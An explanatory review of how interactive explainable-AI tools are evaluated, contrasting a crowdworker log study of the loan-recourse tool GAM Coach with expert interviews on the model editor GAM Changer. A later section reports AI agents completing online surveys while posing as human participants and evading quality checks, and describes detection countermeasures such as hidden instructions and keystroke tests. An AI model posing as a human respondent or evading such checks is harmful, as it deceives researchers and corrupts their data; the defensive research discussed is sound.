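# Testing interactive explanation tools: log studies with lay users and interviews with experts

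## What log studies and expert interviews are, and how explanation tools are usually tested

An explanation tool is an interactive interface that lets people examine why an AI model gives its outputs. Such tools are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Some are for the engineers who build a model, while others are for the doctors, fraud analysts or loan officers who work with its predictions, or for the people the predictions are about.

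Some tools let people change a model's inputs and see how its output changes. In an invented example, a lender's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and rejects those below 50. An applicant who scored 46 opens a web page connected to the model, lowers the requested amount from $12,000 to $9,000, and sees the score rise to 53. The applicant now knows one change that would have reversed the decision.

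It is harder to tell whether the tool works. The applicant may have found the change by luck and still not understand how the model treats income or debt. The change may be useless because the roof costs $12,000 to repair. The applicant may like the page but misread it. To find out, researchers have to test the tool with people, and most disagreements about method are about which people to recruit and what to record.

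### Log studies and expert interviews

A log study mainly uses time-stamped records of what users did in an interface. The software writes a line whenever something happens. For example, a log might show that user 17 changed the amount from 12,000 to 9,000 at 10:42:07, that the score went from 46 to 53 at 10:42:08, and that user 17 opened the help text at 10:42:31. The users are often crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. From the lines, the researchers compute counts (how many users changed the amount), sequences (what they tried after a failed attempt) and times. The log study of GAM Coach, a loan tool much like the one above, had 41 crowdworkers. Logs don't record why users did something, so user 17 may have spent the 23 seconds before opening the help text thinking carefully or taking a phone call.

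In an expert interview, someone with professional or long practical knowledge of the task or of machine learning uses or discusses the tool and answers open questions, usually one to one. Interviewers often ask experts to think aloud, saying what is on their mind as they work. Some also use contextual inquiry, in which they observe and question people who are doing realistic work with the tool. Afterwards the researchers transcribe the recordings, attach short labels to passages and group the labels into themes. The result is a set of themes and reasons, for instance that loan officers ignore the debt figure because it is always a month old. Counts mean little in these studies, because if four of six officers dislike a chart, researchers can't infer what share of all loan officers would.

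*XALIGN* (2026), a typical recent case, presents a visual tool for understanding a model's weather-related predictions. Its developers recruited three experts in explainable AI, meteorology or both, walked them through the tool, used structured tasks to check that they could read the charts, and assessed the tool qualitatively. They defended the small panel as established practice for specialised visualisation systems and proposed long-term case studies with domain experts as the next step.

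### Participants, record and comparison

"Crowd logs" and "expert interviews" each combine decisions about who takes part, what to record and whether to compare anything, but researchers could make these decisions separately.

Participants can be lay people or experts. An expert may be a radiologist who knows nothing about neural networks, or an engineer who trained the network but can't read a scan. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) ask researchers to report expertise in the domain, in data analysis and in AI separately. They say people with deep domain knowledge rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and want to know how the model works overall. Knowledge of AI may matter too. For *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving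 Data* (2026), researchers asked people to assess several ways of explaining an image classifier. Of the background questions, only experience with explainable AI clearly split the answers: people who had it preferred a method called ProtoPNet, and people without it preferred one called ACE. This is weak evidence, because one split among several background questions could be chance.

Studies of explanation tools can record what participants do, such as their clicks, decisions, errors and time on task, or what they say in interviews and questionnaires. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 is a number, but it is still self-report, meaning what participants say about their trust, understanding or satisfaction. The two kinds of record can lead to different conclusions about the same person. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 participants used explanations to predict the decisions of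 a simulated AI. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used, so whether they counted as having understood depended on which record the researchers looked at. Self-reported ratings tracked prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. These analyses were exploratory, but they are a good reason not to substitute one kind of record for the other.

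The last decision is whether to compare conditions. In an observational study, researchers record behaviour without assigning people to different conditions, so there is no control group. In a controlled experiment, they assign people or tasks to conditions, usually at random, and compare the results. If 30 of 40 crowdworkers using an explanation tool find a change that gets the loan approved, researchers can't tell without a comparison how many would have found one with a plain form and enough time.

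Comparing groups of users takes many participants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports an online experiment about credit limits with six conditions. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed about 53 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They recruited 320 people through Prolific and kept 316 after attention checks. Of these, 71% rated their familiarity with AI systems as below moderate, and 81% said the same of applying for a credit limit. Few studies can find 300 experts, but a study can instead have the same few experts work both with and without the tool and compare each expert's results.

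Here are the combinations, filled in for the loan tool:

| Participants | Comparison | Record: behaviour | Record: talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | None | Crowd log study: what crowdworkers click and in what order | Interviews with rejected applicants who tried the tool |
| Lay | Controlled | Share of crowdworkers who find an approvable change, with the tool and with a plain form | Ratings of the lender's decision from both groups |
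| Expert | None | Logs of loan officers' ordinary use over a month | Expert interview: loan officers think aloud and answer questions |
| Expert | Controlled | Errors and minutes per case when the same officers work with and without the tool | The same officers' accounts of how they decided with and without it |

The crowd log study and the expert interview take up two of the eight cells. They differ in both participants and type of record, which makes their results hard to compare. If the crowdworkers' logs show no problems and the loan officers complain, the cause may be that the officers know more, or that people complain more when someone interviews them. To find out which, researchers have to hold one factor fixed, for example by logging the officers too. Some researchers deliberately run studies in several cells. A planned combination of qualitative and quantitative studies on one question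 is called a mixed-methods design.

### Functionally, human- and application-grounded evaluation

Researchers often describe their tests in other terms, which come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that people judged whether a model was interpretable largely on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, and proposed sorting evaluations into three classes.

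Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality, such as how few input features an explanation mentions, and show that their method scores well on it. For the loan tool, they might count how many fields of the form a suggested change touches. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model being tested. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

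Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task, called a proxy task. The participants can be lay people, which makes studies cheaper and the pool of participants larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave three examples. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In the second, forward simulation, they use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. The 200 participants above were doing this. In the third, counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what must change for the output to change. The loan applicant does nearly the same thing with the slider, but can also try out changes.

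In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task with the explanation. The standard example is doctors making diagnoses. Researchers measure the results of the work, for example whether the doctors catch more errors with the explanation than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed a shortened or partial version of the task to save the experts' time. They also wanted a demanding baseline, which was how much an explanation written by a human helps other people do the same task.

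These classes only partly settle the three decisions. Application-grounded evaluation requires domain experts doing the real task. Human-grounded evaluation requires only that the task be simplified; lay people may take part but need not. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants, so it produces no record of what people do or say. No class fixes the comparison, although a human-written baseline is strongly recommended. A crowd log study of an imaginary loan is therefore human-grounded, and so is a randomised experiment with the same crowdworkers and loan, even though only the experiment can show that the tool made a difference. Expert interviews fit the scheme badly. They involve the right people for application-grounded evaluation, but an expert who talks about a tool for an hour may never do the real task with it.

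Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that the classes would inform one another, so that formal measures taken without participants would come to predict results with people. In the 200-person experiment, the researchers tested one such link. Researchers usually measure the correctness of explanations without people. Here they showed people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and did not find a drop in understanding for every drop in correctness. More recently, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, proposed using AI models that handle text and images in place of human participants when evaluating explanations. They expect this to complement user testing rather than replace it.

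### What researchers do in practice

Most papers on explainable AI contain no test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 of these used terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. After dropping 16 as off topic, the team read the other 237 and found that 128 had tested their method with people. That is 0.7% of the whole collection and 54% of the papers that invoked human evaluation. (Their discussion once gives 56%, but 128 out of 237 is 54%.)

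The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" only in titles and abstracts and missed papers that mentioned their user study further down. Other counts also suggest it is too low. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. An AI-run survey of machine-learning papers, published in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), put the share with user studies at 11%, but it left out human-computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common. The share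 depends on which papers are counted, but tests with people are clearly the exception.

User studies of explanation tools vary widely in size. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies. These had between 3 and 680 participants, with a mean of 95, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Studies in healthcare are smaller, with a mean of 34.5 participants across the 82 studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025). The qualitative studies had between 2 and 21 participants, which is normal for interviews. But about half of the quantitative studies (21) had 16 or fewer, which is more worrying. With 16 people, a study comparing two equal groups has only eight in each, while the credit-limit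 researchers thought they needed 53 per condition.

Domain experts take part in a smaller share of the studies covered by general reviews than of those covered by medical ones. Zhang and colleagues identified domain experts as the participants in 35 of their 121 studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that 75 of their 82 studies used people with formal medical training, including medical students, but part of that high share comes from selection, because they had excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, reviewed 146 papers and counted domain experts as the users in 48, non-experts in 38 and AI experts in 22. Another 21 papers did not specify the users.

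Difficulty recruiting experts explains some of this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) recruited only eight sleep scorers, the specialists who read overnight sleep recordings. Many of those approached declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expert knowledge public. Suh and colleagues found several papers with just two or three experts, and many that used college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts.

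Studies often do not report what their participants know. Of the 121 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI and 57 reported their knowledge of the domain. (The review's finer breakdowns do not add up to these totals, so only the totals are safe to use.) In the healthcare review, most of the 116 participant groups had no reported information on their knowledge of AI. Suh and colleagues counted 128 papers that included tests, and 13 of these did not state how many people took part.

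Only 13 of the 126 measurements of explanations that Zhang and colleagues catalogued were logged actions, such as clicks on an explanation or time spent on it. Nearly all the others were self-report. Interviews are the usual qualitative method, used in 19 studies in that review, and Cappuccio and colleagues note that researchers mostly interview domain experts. Of the 46 purely quantitative experiments that Zhang and colleagues found, 22 used crowd platforms. Researchers therefore do tend to collect numbers from crowd workers and to interview experts, but the numbers are usually ratings and test scores, and seldom logs.

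Controlled experiments are the most common design in the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, with 53, compared with 28 interview studies and 18 user observations. However, Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. A controlled experiment that only compares two styles of explanation cannot show that either is better than no explanation. Suh and colleagues found a worse form of this problem in papers whose participants chose between the new method and a plainly defective alternative, with grammatical errors or logical flaws.

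## A log study with 41 crowdworkers: the loan tool GAM Coach

The evaluation of GAM Coach was careful, though it had no comparison condition. GAM Coach is a web tool for people whose loan applications a model has rejected. It proposes changes that would turn the rejection into an approval, and users can specify which changes are possible for them. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. In *GAM COACH*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) logged what 41 crowdworkers did with the tool and concluded that it was useful and that people prefer personalised plans to generic ones. The logs support some of their conclusions much better than others.

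### How the tool finds a plan

GAM Coach works with a generalized additive model (GAM), a model whose prediction is a sum of one curve per input feature. The version in the study adds some terms for pairs of features. For an applicant with 20 features, x₁ to x₂₀, the score is

S = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₀(x₂₀) + pair terms

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that the model has learned from past loans. The model approves the application if S is zero or more. Because the score is a sum, a web browser can recompute it instantly while a user drags a slider.

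To build a plan, the tool divides each feature's range into bins and gives every possible change a distance, which measures how far the new value is from the old one. It then finds the combination of changes with the smallest total distance that lifts S to at least zero. This is an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. In an invented example, an applicant has a score of −0.4. Lowering the loan from $15,000 to $9,000 would add 0.5 to the score and has a distance of 2. Cutting credit utilisation (the share of their available credit that the applicant is using) from 70% to 40% would add 0.45 and has a distance of 3. The tool proposes the smaller loan because that change has the smaller distance. It then excludes that plan and searches again, until it has five plans.

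Users who don't like the five plans can change three settings. They can rate how hard a feature is for them to change, and the tool multiplies the cost of changing it by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". If they choose "impossible", the tool doesn't change that feature. In the example, rating the loan amount "hard" raises the cost of reducing it from 2 to 4, so the tool now proposes lower credit utilisation. Users can also set an acceptable range, such as no loan below $12,000, and the largest number of features a plan may change, which is four by default. Then they click a button and get five new plans.

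Users can also ask what-if questions. Each feature has a card that opens to show a slider, and a bar shows how the score changes as the user drags the slider. These trials don't affect the plans.

### What the crowdworkers did

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They chose a loan as the scenario because many crowdworkers may have dealt with one and nobody needs expert knowledge to imagine it. The model and the applications came from the records of LendingClub, an American lending website.

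Participants watched a three-minute tutorial video and answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the tool shows after certain actions. Everyone worked on the same example, so each question had a known right answer. The instructions said that only people who answered all eight correctly would get the base payment. In fact the researchers paid everyone, but they excluded nine people who got fewer than four right from the analysis, which left 41.

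The participants then pretended to be rejected applicants. They looked through 500 applications that the model had rejected and chose one they felt comfortable adopting, whose details they could adjust. They used the tool freely until they found at least one plan that would satisfy them. After saving it, they either rated how important their settings had been or explained why they had needed none. They also wrote down why they had chosen the saved plan and why they had passed over two others, which the software had picked at random from the first batch. Finally, they uploaded their logs with a click and filled in a survey that asked, among other things, about any plans that had seemed strange.

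### From clicks to measurements

The software recorded every interaction with a timestamp and the associated values. In the chapter *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (2013), Dumais, Jeffries and other researchers at Microsoft and Google recommend that web services log at least each event's time, type and details, the user's session, and any experimental condition. The GAM Coach study had no conditions to log because everyone used the same tool.

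Researchers need rules to turn raw events into measurements. *Show Me My Users* (Wang, AlKadi and Bach, 2023) describes such rules for the Vistorian, a web tool for drawing networks. Over 28 months, the team logged 94 types of event from 2,298 users. Users who cleared their browser's cache got a new identifier when they returned, so the team joined two sessions if the second came from the same internet address and began within a minute of the first one's end. They merged events that fired within a second of each other, for example when a pointer swept across several points. They also sorted users into types, such as "data strugglers", who tried and failed to build a network from their own data. Different rules would have produced different counts of users, sessions and strugglers.

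The log counts for GAM Coach are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that participants tried a median of 5.5 hypothetical values, but a slider passes through many values in a single drag, so the median depends on how the researchers grouped them. Participants opened the explanations of feature names a median of 25 times, which the researchers took as a sign that clear explanations matter. These explanations appear when the pointer rests on a name, so participants may have opened some by accident. The researchers also found that 88% of the people who set an acceptable range changed it again immediately, compared with 28% of those who set a difficulty. They suggested that people need several attempts to learn how the settings work. But a range has a lower and an upper handle, so a person who moves both makes two changes in a row even if they have learned nothing.

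Logs don't record people's reasons. Dumais and colleagues give an example from web search, where someone who leaves a page of results without clicking may have found nothing, or may have found the answer on the page itself. Their chapter recommends adding other kinds of data, and the GAM Coach study does this well by collecting written explanations. Its logs show only that a participant didn't save a plan, but in the explanations one participant objected that "My income is fixed", and another reported skipping a plan because it looked like a bug.

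Wang and colleagues also cite the chapter to defend their design, arguing that a log study shows natural behaviour and can include many participants. This argument is less convincing, because Dumais and colleagues had in mind people who use a search engine for their own purposes, sometimes tens of millions of them. Forty-one people doing a paid, assigned task are closer to what the chapter classes as a lab study, in which participants may try to please the researcher by spending longer on a task than they otherwise would.

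### Did the settings help?

Of the 41 participants, 33 chose a plan that followed their own settings and 8 chose a default plan. Participants went through a median of three batches, or about 15 plans, and took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average to find one they liked. They saved 63 plans in total, of which 49 reflected at least one difficulty setting and 44 reflected at least one range.

With only 41 people, chance alone makes these shares uncertain. A standard way to show this is a 95% confidence interval. For 33 of 41, the Wilson method takes in every true share p that satisfies

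|33/41 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/41)

which gives a range from about 66% to 90%. Here are the intervals for four counts from the study:

| What participants did | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a plan that followed their settings | 33 of 41 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| Tried hypothetical values | 32 of 41 | 78% | 63% to 88% |
| Limited the number of features a plan could change | 12 of 41 | 29% | 18% to 44% |
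| Reported a counterintuitive plan | 7 of 41 | 17% | 9% to 31% |

The method assumes independent observations, so it suits counts of people. It would give too narrow an interval for the 49 of 63 plans, because some participants saved several plans and one person's choices resemble each other. Dumais and colleagues make the same point about search queries from a single user. The intervals also cover only random sampling variation, not differences between crowdworkers and real loan applicants.

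About 10 of the 15 plans that a typical participant saw came from the second batch or later, which Wang and colleagues count as made from the participant's settings. Someone choosing one of the 15 at random would therefore pick a later plan about 67% of the time. That rate is just inside the first interval, which starts at 66%, so the interval does not settle whether people prefer plans made to their settings, even though all of it is well above half.

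People stop when they see a plan they like rather than picking at random, and that raises the benchmark. Suppose that the settings do nothing, and that every batch, including the first, has a one-in-four chance of containing a plan the participant likes. Then 25% of participants stop at the first batch, 44% have stopped by the second and 58% by the third, so the median is three batches, as in the study. The other 75%, or about 31 of 41, choose from a later batch, compared with 33 in the study. So a tool whose settings had no effect could easily have produced the study's main result.

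The settings may still have been useful. Participants rated them as helpful, and their choices differed a lot. Nine of the saved plans came with the loan amount marked "impossible" to change, and six with it marked "very easy". Even without a control group, that is good evidence that no single list of easy and hard changes suits everyone. It's much weaker evidence that the tool's response to the settings led people to better plans. A plan complies with an "impossible" setting if it leaves that feature alone, and the saved plans changed only about two of the 20 features on average, so many default plans would have complied by accident. The researchers could check how many from their existing logs, by testing each participant's first five plans against the settings that the participant made later.

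A control condition would answer the question. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get GAM Coach as it is, and the other half would get the same screen without the settings, with a button that brings up five more default plans. The software can already generate these plans, since it finds different ones by blocking earlier answers. The researchers would then compare how many batches and minutes each group needed, and how many people in each group gave up. The share who chose a late plan would not be a useful comparison, because it would be high in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation), they would need about 64 people per group.

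A cheaper design would use each person as their own control. After a participant enters some settings, the software would show a mix of plans that follow the settings and plans that ignore them, unlabeled and in random order. If the settings are useful, participants should choose the plans that follow them more often than chance would predict.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. They say research on recourse was too young to offer an accepted system to compare against, and that they partly made up for this by letting participants choose not to customise. They could then compare people who used the settings with people who did not, and default plans with customised ones. But participants chose their own groups. The eight who kept a default plan may have been easier to please or in more of a hurry, or the first batch of plans may have happened to suit them. Dumais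 and colleagues say that letting people opt in to a feature does not make a valid experiment, because the people who want it differ from those who don't. Neither design above needs an accepted rival system, since both compare the tool with a version of itself.

The researchers also concede that people pretending to be rejected applicants may not act like real ones. An imagined loan is a proxy task, and participants lose nothing by accepting worse terms. One wrote "I'm fine with the lower loan amount", which is easier to say when you don't need the money. The researchers add that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more educated than the average internet user, and that they have no expertise in law or finance themselves. They recommend research with real applicants and with legal and financial experts before any lender uses the tool. They also mention DECE, another tool for changing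 a model's decisions, whose makers relied on three expert interviews, and call the two approaches complementary.

### Trying out values and changing settings

Of the 41 participants, 32 dragged the sliders to try hypothetical values, although the task didn't require it. They explored 99 features this way before customising them in any way, and went on to set a difficulty or a range for 49 of these (49.5%). Participants did so for 87 of the other 634 features (13.7%). The data support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to customise features they had explored, but don't show that exploring a feature led people to customise it.

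The most likely explanation is that each participant cared more about some features than others. Someone worried about the loan amount will drag its slider and restrict its range, and would restrict the range even without the slider. The screen layout also contributes, because the cards are closed by default and the slider for hypothetical values is on the same card as the controls for the acceptable range, so anyone who opens a card to use one sees the other. Some people also click more than others, so they both explore and customise more features.

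The researchers counted a feature as explored only if the exploring came before any customising, which rules out customising as the cause of exploring. This choice works against their finding, because a feature that someone customised and then explored goes into the comparison group, where it raises the 13.7%. But exploring and customising could still have a common cause. The chi-square test (a statistic of 85, with p below 0.00001) also treats the features as independent, even though they came from only 32 people. The two groups add up to 733 features, but 32 people with 20 features each have only 640, so either some features appear more than once or the comparison group includes other participants.

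In another simple randomised test, the software could switch off the what-if slider on ten features, chosen at random for each participant, and leave it on for the other ten. If participants customised the features with working sliders more often, the sliders would be the cause.

Wang and colleagues draw another conclusion that may be wrong. The plan on offer had changed only 39 of the 99 features that participants explored, and they infer that participants were more interested in the features the tool had left alone. But by default a plan changes at most four of the 20 features. If the count refers to the plan on the screen at the time, 39% of the features people explored came from a fifth or less of the list, which would mean they were particularly interested in what the plan had changed.

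### Strange plans

Seven participants reported plans that made no sense to them. One saw two plans for the same applicant, one to borrow $13 more and the other to borrow $1,613 less. Another participant was baffled that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement. These problems come from the model, whose curves can rise and fall in ways that bankers would not defend. Data scientists can repair these curves with GAM Changer, an editor for this type of model.

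Wang and colleagues conclude that everyday users can discover potentially problematic behaviour in a model when they can see inside it. This is their best-supported finding, and the lack of a control group hardly matters to it, because they claim only that users can do this, and seven participants did. They can't say how often it happens. The survey asked directly about strange plans, so some participants may have reported things they would otherwise have dismissed, and others may have seen strange plans without noticing. The researchers could also use the logs to count how many of the 41 participants got a strange plan, such as one to earn less, and how many of those reported it.

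### Were the participants paying attention?

All these counts are meaningful only if the participants understood the tool and made an effort. Crowdworkers earn money per task, so they have a reason to finish quickly. The study used the quiz and the payments to address this, with mixed results.

Four correct answers out of eight is a low pass mark. If each question had four options, a person guessing at random would pass about 11% of the time. The quiz also can't distinguish cheats from honest people who didn't understand the video. The average ease-of-use rating, 5.02 out of 7, therefore comes only from people who had already shown they could follow the tool, whereas a lender can't exclude people who find its website confusing.

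Wang and colleagues first offered workers $3.50 plus a $1 bonus for well-justified explanations. When the task took longer than expected, they added $2 for everyone, and they gave the bonus to everyone who passed the quiz. Those workers earned $6.50 for a task that took about 32 minutes, judging by three times that workers posted on a forum, or roughly $12 an hour. Offering a bonus for well-justified explanations encourages people to write good reasons. It may also encourage them to customise, because a plan based on their own settings is easier to justify.

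### Were the participants people?

The paper appeared in April 2023, so Wang and colleagues probably collected most or all of their data before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If someone repeated the study today, crowdworkers might use chatbots to write their answers. The study would also need another platform, because Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

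In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases that people often lump together: humans who use an AI model to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and AI agents that operate on a platform as if they were ordinary members. The evidence for each is quite different.

Estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely, mostly because researchers measure different things. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is at best an upper limit on AI use, since people copy text for many reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a stricter rule in a survey about drones, run in summer 2025. They flagged people who copied survey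 text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. This caught 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific group had 50 people, so the 8% has an interval from about 3% to 19%. The researchers also could not confirm who had used AI.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) has more direct evidence. It matched 712,930 submissions on a research platform to chat histories donated by workers who used ChatGPT every week. Only 1% of the submissions showed AI help, and this share did not detectably rise over more than three years. Although 68% of these workers had used AI help at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers almost always paid for assisted work, even where they had forbidden it. The 1% figure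 is the best estimate so far for a good platform, but it misses help from other AI models, and people who cheat a lot may be less willing to donate their histories.

Agents worry researchers more, because an agent could produce an entire log. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gave coherent answers and evaded standard quality checks. To estimate how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five that most reliably told the two apart. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The rate was 6% on Prolific, which is not significantly different, and 41% on a service that drew on Mechanical Turk. Some of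 these failures will have been humans pasting in text.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared ten platforms using 5,200 respondents and found signs of agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like older scripted bots than modern AI. Differences in quality between the human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that Prolific paid for the comparison and that Westwood objected because outsiders can't examine the detector. His objection is fair, but the independent team found much the same ranking, with the least suspected AI on Prolific and the most on Mechanical Turk.

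In a study like GAM Coach, the written explanations are the data most vulnerable to chatbot use, because a chatbot can produce a sensible reason for choosing any plan. Unreliable explanations would make it harder to interpret the clicks. Click logs are of limited help in detecting chatbot use. In the drone survey, the people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else (72 times against 69) and weren't faster. They did worse on a comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

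### Countermeasures

Log studies have an advantage here because they already record behaviour. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that their most effective single test was one that flagged answers with too few keystrokes or an unnaturally even typing rhythm. They also hid instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. No test is enough alone, and one agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes where people took 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward, so it would have lost money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, similarly concludes that removing bogus respondents from opinion polls generally helps, but that no single method does it reliably.

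Blocking copy and paste seems to be a mistake. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and some participants apparently disabled the monitoring script. The researchers recommend asking people not to use AI, asking at the end whether they did, and recording paste events. On Prolific, a request not to use AI cut suspected use from 8% to zero, though with groups of 50 this could be chance. The request also worked on one of the three commercial agents they tested in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the ordinary survey, but completed none of its 30 runs when the survey included the request.

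Platforms have also responded. In the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive lists identity checks, detection of AI-written text and, since February 2026, checks for non-human behaviour (Bradley, 2026). According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers receive credit worth double the cost of any submission flagged by the checks for non-human behaviour. But the guarantee covers only studies built with certain survey tools. GAM Coach ran on its own website next to a Google form, as many explanation tools would, so its makers would have to write their own checks.

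The most useful idea to borrow from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues is to survey a group of people in person. They discarded any test that more than 16% of that group failed, because it couldn't separate honest participants from dishonest ones. In the GAM Coach study, 9 of 50 participants (18%) failed the quiz. If a few dozen people had taken the same quiz with a researcher in the room, Wang and colleagues could better tell whether those nine were cheating or found the tool too hard.

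## Interviews with seven data scientists: the model editor GAM Changer

GAM Coach sometimes offered users absurd plans because the model behind it had odd bumps in its curves. GAM Changer lets the people who build such models see the bumps and edit them out. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Interpretability, Then What?* with seven data scientists, watching and questioning them one at a time. GAM Coach came a year later from the same lead author. Both tools work with generalized additive models, and both studies used LendingClub loan records. The two studies therefore offer a rare chance to compare a crowd log study with expert interviews, although the tools, tasks and participants all differ.

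### How the editor works

GAM Changer draws one feature's curve at a time. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value, such as a patient's age, and the vertical axis shows how much that value adds to or subtracts from the model's score. Because the score is the sum of these amounts, a user can change one curve without changing the others. The user draws a box around part of the curve and picks a tool. One tool replaces that part with a straight line, another flattens it to the height of its left or right edge, and the delete tool sets it to zero so it no longer affects the score.

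The monotonicity tool makes a stretch of curve only rise or only fall. GAM Changer stores a curve as a row of bins with scores f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. For a rising curve, the software looks for new scores g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ … that minimise

Σ wᵢ (gᵢ − fᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the number of records in bin i. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. In an invented example, four bins score 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the third breaks the rise. If the two middle bins hold equally many records, both become 0.3. If the second holds 300 records and the third 100, both become 0.35, because the larger bin counts for more.

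After each edit, the software recalculates the model's accuracy for all the records or only for those inside the box. It also shows how the affected records differ from the rest and keeps a history of edits, each with a time and a note. Users can go back to any earlier version, and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

A physician on the research team used these functions on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The team worried that a hospital relying on the model would deny care to very old patients, so it raised the end of the curve to match the risk for slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 loaded records, which the team accepted because it thought the edited model was safer. The software also showed that the edit mostly affected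 women, who live longer. The example demonstrates the tool well, but it provides little evidence of how well other people could use it, because the physicians helped to make it.

### The sessions

To find outsiders, the researchers advertised on the issue board of InterpretML, a free software library for building GAMs, where users report bugs and request features. The seven participants all built GAMs at work, three of them several times a week. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each spoke with the researchers by video call for about an hour and received a $25 gift card.

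After an eight-minute tutorial, participants opened GAM Changer with a model that predicted whether a LendingClub borrower would repay on time. They got a list of suggested tasks, which began with looking for surprising patterns and then proposed particular edits, such as making the curve for credit scores monotonic and smoothing a sudden drop for loans between $2,000 and $4,000. The researchers said the list was only a guide and participants could edit the model as they saw fit. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud, then filled in a survey and answered open questions about their work.

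The list made good use of an hour, but it makes the edits hard to interpret. A participant who smoothed the loan curve may have considered the drop a mistake, or may have been working through the list. The study did not measure whether anyone's edits improved the loan model. Wang and colleagues say an edited model should be judged by how well it does its intended job, and they planned to follow an edited model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a large hospital.

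### What participants said about their work

The most useful findings are about the participants' jobs. In the United States, the Adverse Action Notice Requirement makes lenders explain why they turned down an applicant, and an explanation based on an odd curve can sound ridiculous to the applicant. Two of the participants in finance said they had to remove such patterns for this reason, which a log of their use of the monotonicity tool would not have shown. One described phone calls in which rejected applicants demand an explanation on the spot, and said the aim was a model that is "easier to explain in adverse action calls".

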